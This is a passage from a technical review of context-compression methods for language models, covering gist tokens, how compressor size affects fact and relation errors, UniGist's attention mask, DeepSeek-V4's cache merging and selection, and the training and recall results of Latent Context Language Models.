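At 4× compression, going from Qwen3 0.6B to 32B raises BLEU from 0.95 to 0.97 but lowers accuracy on relations from 0.83 to 0.69. At 64×, Llama 90B scores higher than Llama 3B on BLEU (0.33 against 0.29) but lower on altered facts (0.53 against 0.62).

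Smaller compressors don't always do better. At 4×, the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B score almost the same, so the decline comes entirely from Qwen3 32B and the two largest Llamas. At 64×, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters do best, and both the smallest and the largest do badly. The largest models' scores on relations at 64× are close to the minimum of 0.25, which a system would get by calling every question unanswerable.

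The results by question type only partly fit the idea that large compressors keep the topic and change the relations. On web passages at 4×, going from Qwen3 0.6B to 32B lowered accuracy on who did what from 84% to 66%, and accuracy on the main topic fell nearly as much, from 78% to 61%. On the FaithEval passages, accuracy on the main topic barely changed (79% and 78%), while accuracy on who did what fell from 84% to 75%. Llama 90B was much worse than Llama 3B at identifying the main topic of both kinds of passage.

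### What a high overlap score can hide

Another of the paper's examples is "The doctor called the nurse after the patient fainted." Suppose this sentence is in the middle of a 200-word passage, and the decoder reproduces everything perfectly except that it swaps the doctor and the nurse. For runs of one to four words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the score is

BLEU = (200/200 × 197/199 × 192/198 × 190/197)^¼ ≈ 0.98

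This is higher than any average in the study, even though the wrong person now makes the call. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's vectors and is meant to reflect meaning, is no more helpful. It stayed between 0.995 and 0.998 for all the Qwen3 compressors at 4×.

But errors like this can't fully explain the results. If the wrong words are scattered, a BLEU score of 0.97 corresponds to only two or three of them in 200. With the Qwen3 32B compressor, 40% of the questions about web passages got wrong answers, or eight in every 20, and two or three wrong words would rarely cause that many.

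The mismatch probably arises because the BLEU scores come from ordinary web text, whereas Guo and colleagues selected the question passages for difficulty. They discarded passages on which all five Qwen3 compressors scored above 80% at 16×. This selection probably didn't create the decline, because it leaves the failures in place, and the Llama compressors also got worse even though they weren't used to select the passages. But it does make the differences look larger. For example, if one compressor fails on 50 of 1,000 passages and another on 100, they score 95% and 90%. Discarding 800 passages that both handled correctly lowers the scores to 75% and 50%.

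The paper also doesn't report how well a model answers these questions from the original text, so some of the errors may not come from compression.

For some standard tests, the paper reports scores with the original text and with no text for comparison. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the F1 score was 33.3 with the original text and 9.1 with no text. At 4× compression, it was 24.1 with the 0.6B compressor, 20.8 with the 4B one and 14.6 with the 32B one. Exact match for the 32B compressor was only 0.5%, lower than the 2.7% with no text, so its answers may have been in the wrong format. On five BIG-Bench Hard tasks with compressed worked examples, accuracy was 65.2% with the 0.6B compressor and 60.9% with the 32B one, compared with 70.4% with uncompressed examples and 50.0% with none. These results are better evidence that the largest compressors lose useful information,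 though they don't show which kind of error is responsible.

### Two proposed causes

Guo and colleagues link fact replacement to the *effective rank* of the gist tokens, which measures how many independent directions their vectors use:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The argument is that larger compressors spread their vectors over more directions, so related meanings stay available. The decoder could then output "red" where the text said "white".

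The reported values don't support this very well. Effective rank rises from 857 for Qwen3 0.6B to 1,067 for 4B and 1,169 for 32B. Most of the increase comes between 0.6B and 4B, where accuracy on altered facts didn't fall at any compression ratio. Llama 11B and Qwen3 8B have nearly the same effective rank (1,149 and 1,134), but Llama 11B scored about ten points lower on altered facts at both 4× and 16×.

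Guo and colleagues also found that higher effective rank correlated with lower accuracy on altered facts. But the correlation is from the later part of training, when effective rank is falling. Accuracy normally rises as training continues, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

The best causal evidence is an experiment in which Guo and colleagues removed the weakest directions from Qwen3 8B's gist tokens at 16×. The mildest version raised accuracy on ConflictQA from 89.3% to 91.0%, about 23 more correct answers out of 1,356, which closed about a third of the gap to the 4B compressor. Removing more directions lowered accuracy to 78.0%. Some of the weak directions therefore seem to be harmful, but the experiment didn't include the 32B or 90B compressors, where there was much more accuracy to recover.

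They link changed relations to *conditional entropy*, which measures how spread out the decoder's next-token probabilities are, given the gist tokens and the correct preceding text. If the decoder assigns a probability of 0.99 to "nurse" and 0.01 to "patient" after "The doctor called the", the entropy is 0.08 bits. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.97 bits. Entropy was higher with the larger compressors than with the mid-sized ones, and higher entropy was associated with more wrong answers about relations.

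This explanation nearly restates the problem, since a decoder that can't tell from the gist tokens who called whom will sometimes get it wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the larger compressors' lower training loss, because a decoder that gives the correct tokens a higher probability is normally more certain. The lower total loss may have come mostly from its continuation component.

The paper's theoretical argument is that overall meaning and detail compete for space:

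I(X; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(X; Z | S)

The information that gist tokens hold about a text is divided between its overall meaning and everything else in it. If the total is fixed, storing more of one means storing less of the other. But the gist tokens should have enough space at 4× compression, where there are 64 vectors for 256 tokens of text, because Kuratov and colleagues fitted far more text than that into a single vector.

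It's also unclear whether the compressor or the decoder replaces the facts. Guo and colleagues attribute the replacements to the larger compressors' own knowledge, but the decoder writes the reconstruction. If the gist tokens leave the strawberry's colour vague, the decoder may fill in "red" itself. Guo and colleagues say the two measures don't give a complete causal account.

### Is size really the cause?

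All the compressors trained on the same data for one pass, with the same batch size and a peak learning rate of 0.0001. The comparison may still be unfair, because larger models usually need a lower learning rate. Meta trained the 70B version of Llama 3 with half the peak rate it used for the 8B version. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* used a peak rate of 0.00006 for a compressor of only 0.6B parameters after the initial adapter training.

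The larger compressors reached a lower loss, so their training didn't simply fail. But the rate may have suited them less well, and the paper reports no runs at other rates or repeated runs at the same rate. Guo and colleagues also used reconstruction loss to choose which version of each compressor to keep, although they argue that good reconstruction scores can hide unfaithful text.

The larger compressor's disadvantage shrank with other decoders. With the Llama decoder at 16×, the Qwen3 4B compressor scored an average of 16.5 points more than the 32B one across the four sets of questions. The gap fell to 9.8 points when both used Qwen3 4B as the decoder, and to 6.3 points, less than half the original gap, when each compressor had a decoder of its own size. In that last case, the 32B compressor still scored lower even though its decoder was eight times as large as the 4B compressor's.

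The test on another corpus, abstracts of scientific papers, included only the 0.6B, 4B and 8B compressors. On every set of questions, the 8B compressor scored higher than the 0.6B one but three to six points lower than the 4B one. This supports the advantage of mid-sized compressors but doesn't show how the largest, which had the biggest losses in the main experiment, would perform on this corpus.

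The test of loss weights is even less informative because it covered only the 0.6B and 4B compressors. Equal weights for reconstruction and continuation worked best for both, but a 32B or 90B compressor might need more weight on reconstruction.

### Evidence from other systems

These results don't directly contradict the suggestion by Deng and colleagues that larger models might lose less. Their gist tokens store keys and values at every layer, so a gist token in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, would hold 2.5 times as much data as one in the 8B model, which has 32. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, every compressor outputs vectors of the same size for the same decoder, so a larger compressor gets no extra storage.

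Compression can improve when the compressor and decoder grow together. In *No Mean Feat*, Feldman and Artzi tested four sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models' F1 scores with compressed text came closer to their scores without compression. However, the tests used ordinary reading-comprehension questions, where a model's general knowledge is more likely to help than to mislead it.

*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* has the most direct comparison, because it varies the compressor and decoder separately. All three systems below are at 16×, and training adjusted the decoder as well as the compressor:

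| Compressor | Decoder | RULER, 4K | RULER, 16K | LongBench | LongHealth5 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | 75.1 | 65.9 | 37.3 | 67.5 | 81.1 |
| 4B | 4B | 71.3 | 62.0 | 39.0 | 69.8 | 83.2 |
| 0.6B | 8B | 71.2 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 64.8 | 77.3 |

The larger compressor scored about four points lower on RULER, which mostly tests exact recall, and about two points higher on LongBench (mixed long-context tasks), LongHealth5 (multiple-choice questions about patient records) and GSM8K. This looks a bit like the trade-off between meaning and detail that Guo and colleagues describe, but the GSM8K problems were compressed too, and solving them requires exact numbers. The differences are also fairly small. In the same paper, changing only the learning rate in the last stage of training moved the 4K RULER score by about two points.

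The larger decoder reduced the pretraining loss much more than the larger compressor did, but most of its test scores were lower than the 4B decoder's. The researchers suspect that their training data, which they had tuned for the 4B decoder, didn't suit the 8B one. The 4B model also scored higher on several of the tests when the models read uncompressed text. And a larger decoder can lower the loss by predicting text better, without making better use of the gist tokens.

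A small compressor also saves computation. Lv and colleagues note that many compressors are almost as large as their decoders, so compressing a text can take about as long as reading the original. They found that computation is better used on a larger decoder. A 90B compressor needs roughly ten times as much computation to read a text as an 8B decoder does.

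## Placing gist tokens throughout the text: UniGist and compressed attention

Changing which tokens the model attends to can improve recall a lot, while using a larger compressor doesn't reliably help. In *UniGist* (2025), Deng and colleagues removed the segments that their earlier designs relied on. At 4× compression, the new model came close to full attention on synthetic recall. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has since built a related kind of compression into models that process up to a million tokens.

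### A window that moves with the text

Deng and colleagues suspect that training with segments lets the model predict most tokens from nearby uncompressed text, so it learns little about using gist tokens. In the segment-trained model they examined, much of the attention went to the first few tokens of the current segment, even when these were irrelevant.

UniGist inserts a gist token after every few ordinary tokens, all the way through the text. Every token can attend to all the earlier gist tokens, but only to the ordinary tokens in a short window just before it. There are also some special tokens at the very start, called sink tokens, which stay available throughout:

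visible(t) = (sink tokens ∪ gist tokens ∪ window of t) ∩ tokens up to t

With 2× compression, one sink token S and a window that covers the current pair of tokens and the pair before it, a text of eight tokens becomes

S x₁ x₂ G₁ x₃ x₄ G₂ x₅ x₆ G₃ x₇ x₈ G₄

and the mask allows the following:

| Token | Tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|
| x₅ | S, G₁, G₂, x₃, x₄, itself |
| x₇ | S, G₁, G₂, G₃, x₅, x₆, itself |
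| G₄ | S, G₁, G₂, G₃, x₅, x₆, x₇, x₈, itself |

x₇ can't attend to x₁, x₂, x₃ or x₄, so it has to get their content from the gist tokens. (A little can also reach it through x₅ and x₆, which could attend to x₃ and x₄.)

The real model has 128 sink tokens and a window of about 128 ordinary tokens. At 4× compression, the 10,001st token of a text can attend to the sink tokens, 2,500 gist tokens and the window, or about 2,750 tokens instead of 10,001. The window is the same size throughout the text, so the number of nearby uncompressed tokens a token can attend to does not vary between zero and 2,000 depending on its position.

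Going by Vakilian and colleagues' measurements, a 128-token window is still enough for most predictions. For the rest, UniGist has to use its gist tokens, whereas a model trained on segments can often get the necessary information from the current segment.

UniGist includes sink tokens because attention weights always add up to one. When no token is relevant to a head, the weight still has to go somewhere, and models usually learn to put it on the first few tokens of the text. UniGist would compress and delete those tokens, so it adds permanent sink tokens. Without them, the loss was higher and training was less stable, with frequent spikes in the gradients. Deng and colleagues show this only for steps 50 to 100 of training, so it's unclear how much the sink tokens improve the finished model.

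Inserting gist tokens also pushes the ordinary tokens further apart. At 4× compression, a word 1,000 tokens back would appear 1,250 tokens back, which could cause errors in a model that has already learned to use distances. UniGist avoids this by giving each gist token the same position number as the ordinary token after it. The sequence x₁ x₂ G₁ x₃ x₄ G₂ x₅ gets the numbers 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, so x₁ and x₅ are still four places apart.

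### Reordering the tokens for the GPU

A GPU computes attention in blocks of 64 or 128 tokens and saves time only when it can skip a whole block. In UniGist's layout, nearly every block contains some gist tokens, which all later tokens can attend to, so the GPU can skip almost none of them.

Deng and colleagues solve this by moving all the gist tokens to the end of the sequence in memory. At 4× compression, a text of 32,768 tokens fills 642 blocks of 64 tokens, including the gist and sink tokens. Before the move, computing attention for the last text token requires all 642 blocks. Afterwards, it requires only the 128 blocks of gist tokens, two blocks of sink tokens and a few for the window. The result stays the same because the program applies the mask using each token's original position.

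At 128K tokens, one attention layer took 272 milliseconds with 4× compression, compared with 864 for full attention. At 16K tokens, it took 6.5 milliseconds, compared with 13.8. These times cover only attention, and the rest of the model must process 25% more tokens because of the added gist tokens.

When the trained model reads a long prompt, it works through one segment at a time and deletes the ordinary tokens that have left the window. This doesn't bring back the boundary effect, because every token can attend to the same tokens as in training. It also saves more memory than the earlier designs. After a 16K prompt at 4× compression, the cache holds about 4,350 tokens (4,096 gist tokens, the sink tokens and the window), so it is 3.8 times smaller than the full cache. The earlier designs could make it only 2.9 times smaller.

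### Close to full attention at 4×

Deng and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and 1 billion tokens of instructions and answers. They gave two earlier gist methods the same training, but in segments. These are the scores at 4× compression on *HELMET*, with contexts of 32K tokens:

| Task | Full attention | Full attention, fine-tuned | AutoCompressor | Activation Beacon | UniGist |
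|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved passages | 74.5 | 72.7 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Questions about long documents | 43.5 | 43.8 | 36.4 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| Summarization | 28.9 | 26.8 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| Many-shot learning | 81.8 | 79.5 | 40.1 | 79.2 | 85.8 |
| Reranking | 55.1 | 48.4 | 20.9 | 34.4 | 45.5 |
| Synthetic recall | 99.3 | 97.4 | 23.2 | 61.8 | 91.3 |

UniGist scored about 6% lower than the fine-tuned full-attention model on both synthetic recall and reranking, the two tasks that compression had previously hurt most. Its largest relative loss was 15%, on summarization. So gist tokens don't always hurt precise recall the most, although ROUGE, which was used to score the summaries, is a poor measure of how many facts a summary retains.

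The full-attention model received the same fine-tuning as UniGist, but not its training on 16 billion tokens of general text. This extra training may be why UniGist did better on long documents and many-shot learning.

With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, UniGist scored 82.3 on synthetic recall, compared with 47.1 for Activation Beacon and 85.6 for fine-tuned full attention. The best of four eviction methods, again used without training, scored only 31.6 with the 8B model.

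UniGist also reached its recall score without reconstruction training. Like AutoCompressor, it was trained only to predict ordinary tokens. In Deng and colleagues' earlier experiments, adding a reconstruction loss had raised synthetic recall at 4× compression to about 62. Training on prediction can therefore teach a model precise recall, at least at this ratio, if the model can rely less on uncompressed text for its predictions.

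The comparison with Activation Beacon doesn't prove that removing the segments made the difference, because UniGist also has sink tokens, new position numbers and a much smaller window. The window test is better evidence. In shorter training runs with the 3B model, scores on retrieved passages and synthetic recall were both highest with a window of 128 tokens. A larger window made recall worse even though it let the model read more of the original text, which fits the idea that nearby text is a shortcut. A smaller window also lowered the scores, probably because it left the model too little recent text to predict language well.

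Perplexity no longer rises at particular positions in the text, and the model does as well as before on short tests of general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. It scored 83.9 on GSM8K, compared with 83.6 for the original model. Many of these solutions are probably long enough that part of the question left the window before the model finished, so it must have been able to use some compressed numbers.

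Deng and colleagues report accuracy only at 4× compression. Their earlier changes to the training loss barely helped at 16×, and it isn't clear whether removing segments would work better at that ratio.

### Gist tokens at the ends of sentences

UniGist spaces its gist tokens evenly, so one may land in the middle of a name. *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression* (Tarasov and colleagues, November 2025) instead places them after each full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The gist tokens can attend to their whole sentence and to all earlier gist tokens. Ordinary tokens can attend only to earlier tokens in their own sentence and to the gist tokens of the sentences before it.

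This design still has boundaries, but they come every sentence instead of every 2,048 tokens. The first word of each sentence has only gist tokens before it, so the model is constantly trained to use them. Training first adjusted only the new gist tokens' vectors, for 0.1 billion tokens, and then the whole model, for another 4 billion.

Recall rose from 1% with one gist token per sentence to 90% with four and 95% with eight. With four, the average compression ratio on the long-context tests was about 6×. Activation Beacon scored 88% on the same recall test at 2× compression, though with a different model, Qwen2-7B. The test had only 100 examples per task, so the two-point difference between Activation Beacon and four gist tokens per sentence means little.

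Other scores for Llama-3.2-3B fell even when recall was high:

| Gist tokens per sentence | Many-shot learning | Answers with citations | HellaSwag | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 49.8 |
| 2 | 67.4 | 17.7 | 66.6 | 53.6 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 54.6 |
| 8 | 63.0 | 22.4 | 67.9 | 55.2 |
| Original model | 68.2 | 30.0 | 70.9 | 59.2 |

Tarasov and colleagues say 2× to 8× compression causes no significant loss, but even with eight gist tokens per sentence, the score for answers with citations was a quarter lower than the original model's. HellaSwag and ARC use short texts, and UniGist showed no comparable loss on short tests. The loss may come from having almost no uncompressed text at the start of each sentence. It could also come from the training, because the original model didn't get the extra 4 billion tokens.

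Depending on punctuation causes problems. The many-shot test lists questions with numbered labels, such as "label: 4", and has no full stop after the label, so the model compressed each label with the next question instead of its own. Adding a full stop nearly doubled the score. The number of gist tokens per sentence is also fixed, so a sentence with ten figures gets no more space than a two-word sentence.

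### Merging cache entries in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. They compress their context without adding any tokens to it. Each layer computes a cache entry of 512 numbers for every token, which serves as both key and value, and then merges the entries of neighbouring tokens into one:

C = Σⱼ sⱼ ⊙ cⱼ

sⱼ = softmax of (zⱼ + bⱼ) over the tokens in the block

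Here cⱼ is the entry for token j. The layer computes the scores zⱼ from the token's hidden state, and bⱼ is a learned adjustment for the token's position in the block. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, so each of the 512 numbers in an entry has its own set of weights.

This is a learned version of the averaging that Petrov and colleagues tested, and it can preserve the order of tokens better. Suppose again that the digit 4 has the entry (4, 0) and the digit 7 has (0, 4). A plain average gives (2, 2) for both 47 and 74. Now suppose that the first number takes 90% of its value from the first token, while the second takes 80% from the second token:

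47 → (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0, 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 4) = (3.6, 3.2)

74 → (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4, 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0) = (0.4, 0.8)

The model alternates between layers that use two versions of this method. Compressed Sparse Attention merges every four tokens into one entry. Each entry also draws on the four tokens before its block, so a name split across two blocks can still fit in one entry. Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash has 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second. The remaining two layers use only recent text.

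### Selecting what to read

At 4:1, a million tokens still leave 250,000 entries, too many to read for every new token. A small component called the lightning indexer therefore gives each entry a relevance score:

score(t, s) = Σₕ wₜₕ · ReLU(qₜₕ · kₛ)

kₛ is a short key for merged entry s, qₜₕ is one of 64 short queries for the current token t, and wₜₕ is that query's weight. ReLU turns negative values into zero. V4-Flash then attends only to the 512 entries with the highest scores, which cover about 2,000 tokens of text, and V4-Pro to the top 1,024. Unlike eviction, this doesn't delete the other entries, so the next token can select different ones. The layers with 128:1 compression need no selection. They have fewer than 8,000 entries for a million tokens and attend to all of them.

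Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed, the same window size that worked best in UniGist. The model needs this window because a token can't attend to the merged entry of its own block, which would include later tokens. Instead of adding sink tokens to handle unneeded attention, as UniGist does, DeepSeek lets the attention weights in each head add up to less than one.

Like gist tokens, the merged entries are learned vectors that replace the originals at regular intervals. But a gist token passes through the layers and uses attention to collect information from the text, whereas a merged entry is a weighted average within one layer. The gist-token models so far also have no selection step and attend to every gist token. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 times as many as Deng and colleagues used to convert a finished model.

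*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* distinguishes this approach from compressors that reduce the number of tokens the decoder processes. DeepSeek-V4 still processes every prompt token, although merging and selection mean that attention takes much less computation. The researchers point out that the two approaches could be combined.

### Recall at a million tokens

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of that of DeepSeek-V3.2, its predecessor. DeepSeek tested recall at this length with MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one. The score measures how closely the text matches, so it gives partial credit. CorpusQA, the other test, is closer to real use:

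| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, no reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| V4-Flash, maximum reasoning | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |

In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Pro did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and worse than Claude Opus 4.6, both leading models at the time. Reasoning before answering made a much larger difference than model size. One possible reason is that each reasoning token triggers a new selection, giving the model another chance to find the right passage.

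DeepSeek V4's recall on MRCR was stable up to 128K tokens and then declined. Compression may not be the cause, since models with full attention also get worse at recall as the context grows. DeepSeek gives no scores for a version of V4 without compression, so the effect of merging and selection on recall is unknown.

### Less merging in V4.1

DeepSeek's next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), merges much less. It drops the 128:1 layers. Its lower layers merge entries only 2:1, and its upper layers don't merge them at all.

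The cache is still only about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's, mainly because layers now share it. The lower half of the model keeps three caches at half length, and the upper half shares a single full-length one. The whole model therefore stores 2.5 entries per token, compared with about 5.4 in V4-Flash. DeepSeek also stores each number in about 4 bits instead of 8. Excluding the window of recent tokens, each token takes up 890 bytes, compared with 128 KiB in Llama 3 8B.

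DeepSeek's stated reasons for these changes are efficiency and a simpler design, not better recall. But the changes also affect how the model could lose a detail. In the upper layers, each token of a serial number has its own entry, so the number can't be lost through merging there. The model can still fail to select those entries, because each layer reads only 512. The first upper layer also narrows the whole context to at most 16,384 candidates, and the later upper layers can select only from those.

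DeepSeek found no systematic loss of ability in its tests, but warns that selection errors could cause failures in cases it hasn't tested. On LongBench-V2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, the base model scored 45.2 and V4-Flash scored 44.7. Those questions don't require the model to reproduce an exact string.

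## Training a compressor on hundreds of billions of tokens, and getting the detail back

DeepSeek builds compression into a model from the start, which takes trillions of tokens of training. Attaching a separate compressor to a finished model and training the two together takes less compute. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* does this with far more data than earlier gist-token work. Its Latent Context Language Models (LCLMs) pair a 0.6-billion-parameter compressor with a 4-billion-parameter decoder and were trained on nearly 400 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as UniGist. At 4× compression, they find hidden strings almost as reliably as the uncompressed model. At 16×, they miss many strings but can recover most of those by retrieving parts of the original text.

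### From text to gist tokens

The compressor is Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a model designed to turn passages into vectors for search. The decoder is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary chat model. At 16× compression, a document goes through four steps:

1. The system cuts the text into windows of 1,024 tokens.
2. The compressor reads each window separately and produces a last hidden state for every token.
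3. The system averages these states in groups of 16, which gives 64 vectors per window.
4. An adapter, a small two-layer network, converts each vector to the size that the decoder takes as input.

The decoder reads these vectors, which the paper calls latent tokens, in place of the document, and then reads the question as ordinary text. Latent tokens serve the same purpose as gist tokens, but the method doesn't add any tokens to the text to collect them. Each latent token is a single vector, as in ICAE.

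Because the windows are independent, the compressor can process 32 of them at once, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But a window can start in the middle of a story. If it begins with "She refused", the compressor has no access to the earlier text that identifies her, so the decoder has to make that connection.

### Mixing compressed and ordinary text

Many earlier compressors trained on documents with the first part compressed and the rest left as text to predict. LCLM training alternates compressed segments with ordinary text. A document of 10,000 tokens has four to six compressed segments, and the loss covers only the ordinary text after each one. The model therefore has to continue directly from gist tokens several times per document. Deng and colleagues' models did worst in this situation, at the start of a segment.

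About 17% of the pretraining mixture is reconstruction, in which the model receives a compressed document and has to repeat it. The rest is web text, code, worked reasoning, long documents and instructions. When the researchers first tried reconstruction alone, the model learned to repeat texts almost perfectly but couldn't do anything else, even with the decoder's weights frozen. The vectors apparently acted as a command to recite, much like the single vectors that Tarasov and colleagues fitted. Training on prediction alone made the model lose exact strings instead.

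*Latent Context Compilation* (2026) reports a similar balance. With 2,000 examples meant to preserve the model's general abilities, adding reconstruction data lowered its score on later tasks from 3.29 to 2.78. With 8,000 such examples, the same addition helped, and the score peaked at 3.53. The effect of reconstruction seems to depend on how much other training goes with it, which could partly explain why it hurt SAC but helped Deng and colleagues' model.

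### The four stages

LCLM training starts with the smallest part and gradually adds the others. These are the token counts for the 16× model:

| Stage | Parts that train | Tokens read by the compressor | Tokens read by the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adapter | 17.5 billion | 21.3 billion |
| 1 | Adapter and compressor | 35.1 billion | 42.6 billion |
| 2 | All three, the decoder at a low learning rate | 82.4 billion | 100.1 billion |
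| 3 | All three, on instructions and answers | 60.4 billion | 37.2 billion |

The total of nearly 400 billion adds the two columns together, so the compressor itself read about 195 billion tokens.

Training all the parts from the beginning worked less well. The decoder has not been trained on vectors like these, so the early errors are large, and correcting them all at once damages what both models have already learned.

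In early experiments, freezing the decoder, as Ge and colleagues did with ICAE, or adjusting it only with LoRA gave substantially worse results. In one set of stage 2 runs at 16× compression, raising the decoder's learning rate tenfold increased the average RULER score at 4K tokens from 62.3 to 71.6. Part of what looks like a failure of compression may therefore come from a decoder that hasn't learned to use the gist tokens.

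Changing the decoder slightly lowered its RULER scores when compression was switched off. The three trained decoders scored 0.2 to 1.6 points lower than the original model at 4K tokens, and 2.0 to 4.4 points lower at 16K. On LongBench, they scored slightly higher.

### What the design search found

To choose the design, the researchers trained many small versions from random weights, each on 38 billion tokens at 16× compression. Starting with a pretrained compressor could have biased the comparison toward the design it was pretrained with. Qwen3-Embedding, for example, already encodes the meaning of a passage in a final token.

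Averaging gave a training loss as low as that of dedicated gist tokens, or lower. The search compared designs only by this loss, which is a poor guide to recall. Results from the full-size models are more informative. At the same learning rate, a model with dedicated gist tokens scored 42.0 on RULER at 4K tokens and one with averaging scored 62.3, though the two runs differed in other ways too. *SeDeM* (2026), a later compressor for question answering, also averages neighbouring hidden states and adds no tokens to the text. It takes the states from a chosen layer, not necessarily the last.

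The search also tested concatenation, which joins the 16 hidden states end to end instead of averaging them, so the adapter receives every state in order and then shrinks the result. The two methods had similar training losses, but in the full-size models concatenation preserved long strings better. When one 32-digit identifier was hidden in 4K tokens of essays, concatenation found it 76.6% of the time at 8× compression and 62.4% at 16×, compared with 64.2% and 54.6% for averaging. Concatenation also scored six to nine points higher on multiple-choice questions about patient records at all three ratios.

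The researchers still chose averaging because they were mainly interested in 16× compression, where it did slightly better overall. On the English part of LongBench, averaging scored 39.1 and concatenation scored 36.2. Almost all of that gap comes from one of the 16 tasks, finding the paragraph that matches a summary (81.5 against 37.0). For someone who mostly needs exact strings, concatenation looks like the better choice.

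Window size made the largest difference. RULER scores at 4K tokens were 24.9 with 16-token windows, 58.4 with 256-token windows and 62.3 with 1,024-token windows. With 16-token windows, the compressor processes each 16-token stretch in isolation. A sentence that gives a magic number for some keyword can easily be split between two windows, so the number may be compressed without its keyword. Overlapping the longer windows did not consistently improve results.

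The compressor also did better when its tokens could attend only to earlier ones, scoring 75.1 on RULER compared with 71.6 for attention in both directions. Feldman and Artzi had found the opposite in their smaller experiments. Some tasks were exceptions, such as variable tracking, where attention in both directions scored higher (91.0 against 83.9).

### How much recall the training bought

RULER's average gives its 13 tasks equal weight, as *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) explains, but the LCLMs do much better on some tasks than on others. These are the LCLM scores at 16K tokens, the longest context in the RULER tests, next to those of the original decoder with the full text:

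| Task | Full text | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Needles** | | | | |
| One number in repetitive filler | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 97.0 |
| One number in essays | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 90.0 |
| One identifier in essays | 99.8 | 98.0 | 83.6 | 59.4 |
| One number, a few other needles | 99.2 | 99.0 | 94.8 | 78.2 |
| One number, filler made of needles | 94.8 | 99.6 | 87.4 | 65.2 |
| One identifier, filler made of needles | 99.8 | 95.2 | 83.6 | 34.4 |
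| Several numbers for one keyword | 98.6 | 98.7 | 93.3 | 71.8 |
| Numbers for several keywords | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 70.3 |
| **Multi-hop** | | | | |
| Variable tracking | 99.8 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 72.3 |
| **Aggregation** | | | | |
| Ten most common words | 87.9 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 21.7 |
| Three most frequent made-up words | 98.8 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| **Question answering** | | | | |
| Answer in one passage | 78.2 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 62.6 |
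| Answer needs two passages | 59.0 | 59.8 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| **Average of all 13** | 93.5 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |

The needle tests average 98.5 at 4× compression, compared with 99.0 for the full text, so precise recall is close to solved at this ratio and length. The average falls to 91.5 at 8× and 70.8 at 16×.

The LCLMs seem to recall detail better than Deng and colleagues' model with interleaved gist tokens, which scored 40.6 on synthetic recall at 4×, 26.9 at 8× and 13.8 at 16×. Three of the four tests behind that score are RULER tasks, two with filler made of needles and one with several numbers for one keyword. On these three, the LCLMs average 97.8 at 4×, 88.1 at 8× and 57.1 at 16×.

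The improvement can't be attributed to the extra training data alone, because the LCLMs also have a different design, reconstruction data and a newer decoder, and the researchers didn't train the same design on different amounts of data. UniGist reached 91.3 on synthetic recall at 4× compression and a longer context after training on only 17 billion tokens, so a good design needs far less data at that ratio. The larger advance is at 8× and 16×, where Deng and colleagues' changes to the training loss had helped little or not at all.

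Long strings remain hard to recall. At 16× compression, the LCLM finds 90.0% of single numbers in essays but only 59.4% of identifiers. If an identifier takes about 20 tokens and errors are independent, 59.4% corresponds to a per-token accuracy of 97.4%. With many similar identifiers in the filler, recall falls to 34.4%, probably because the model also has to distinguish between them.

The final stage of training has a large effect on this task. After the design tests, the researchers improved their data for stage 3, and the score for identifiers among other identifiers at 4K tokens and 16× compression rose from 48.6 to 63.2. The design appears to have stayed the same, so the vectors may not yet be holding as much as they can at 16×.

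Compression lowers scores on only one of the two aggregation tasks, listing the ten most common words. The model must compare the counts of many words across the whole text, and even at 4× the LCLM scores about a quarter lower than the original decoder. In Hsieh and colleagues' design, longer texts contain more rare words but the same number of common ones, which makes the common words harder to pick out. At 4K tokens the gap is smaller, with the 4× model scoring 90.8 and the original decoder 97.7. The other task is unaffected, probably because its three target words occur so often that the model can lose many occurrences and still identify them.

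Partial credit makes some of the scores look better. According to *AnchorKV* (2026), when a RULER task has several correct items, the score is the share the model finds. A score of 72.3 on variable tracking therefore doesn't mean that the model traced 72.3% of the chains completely.

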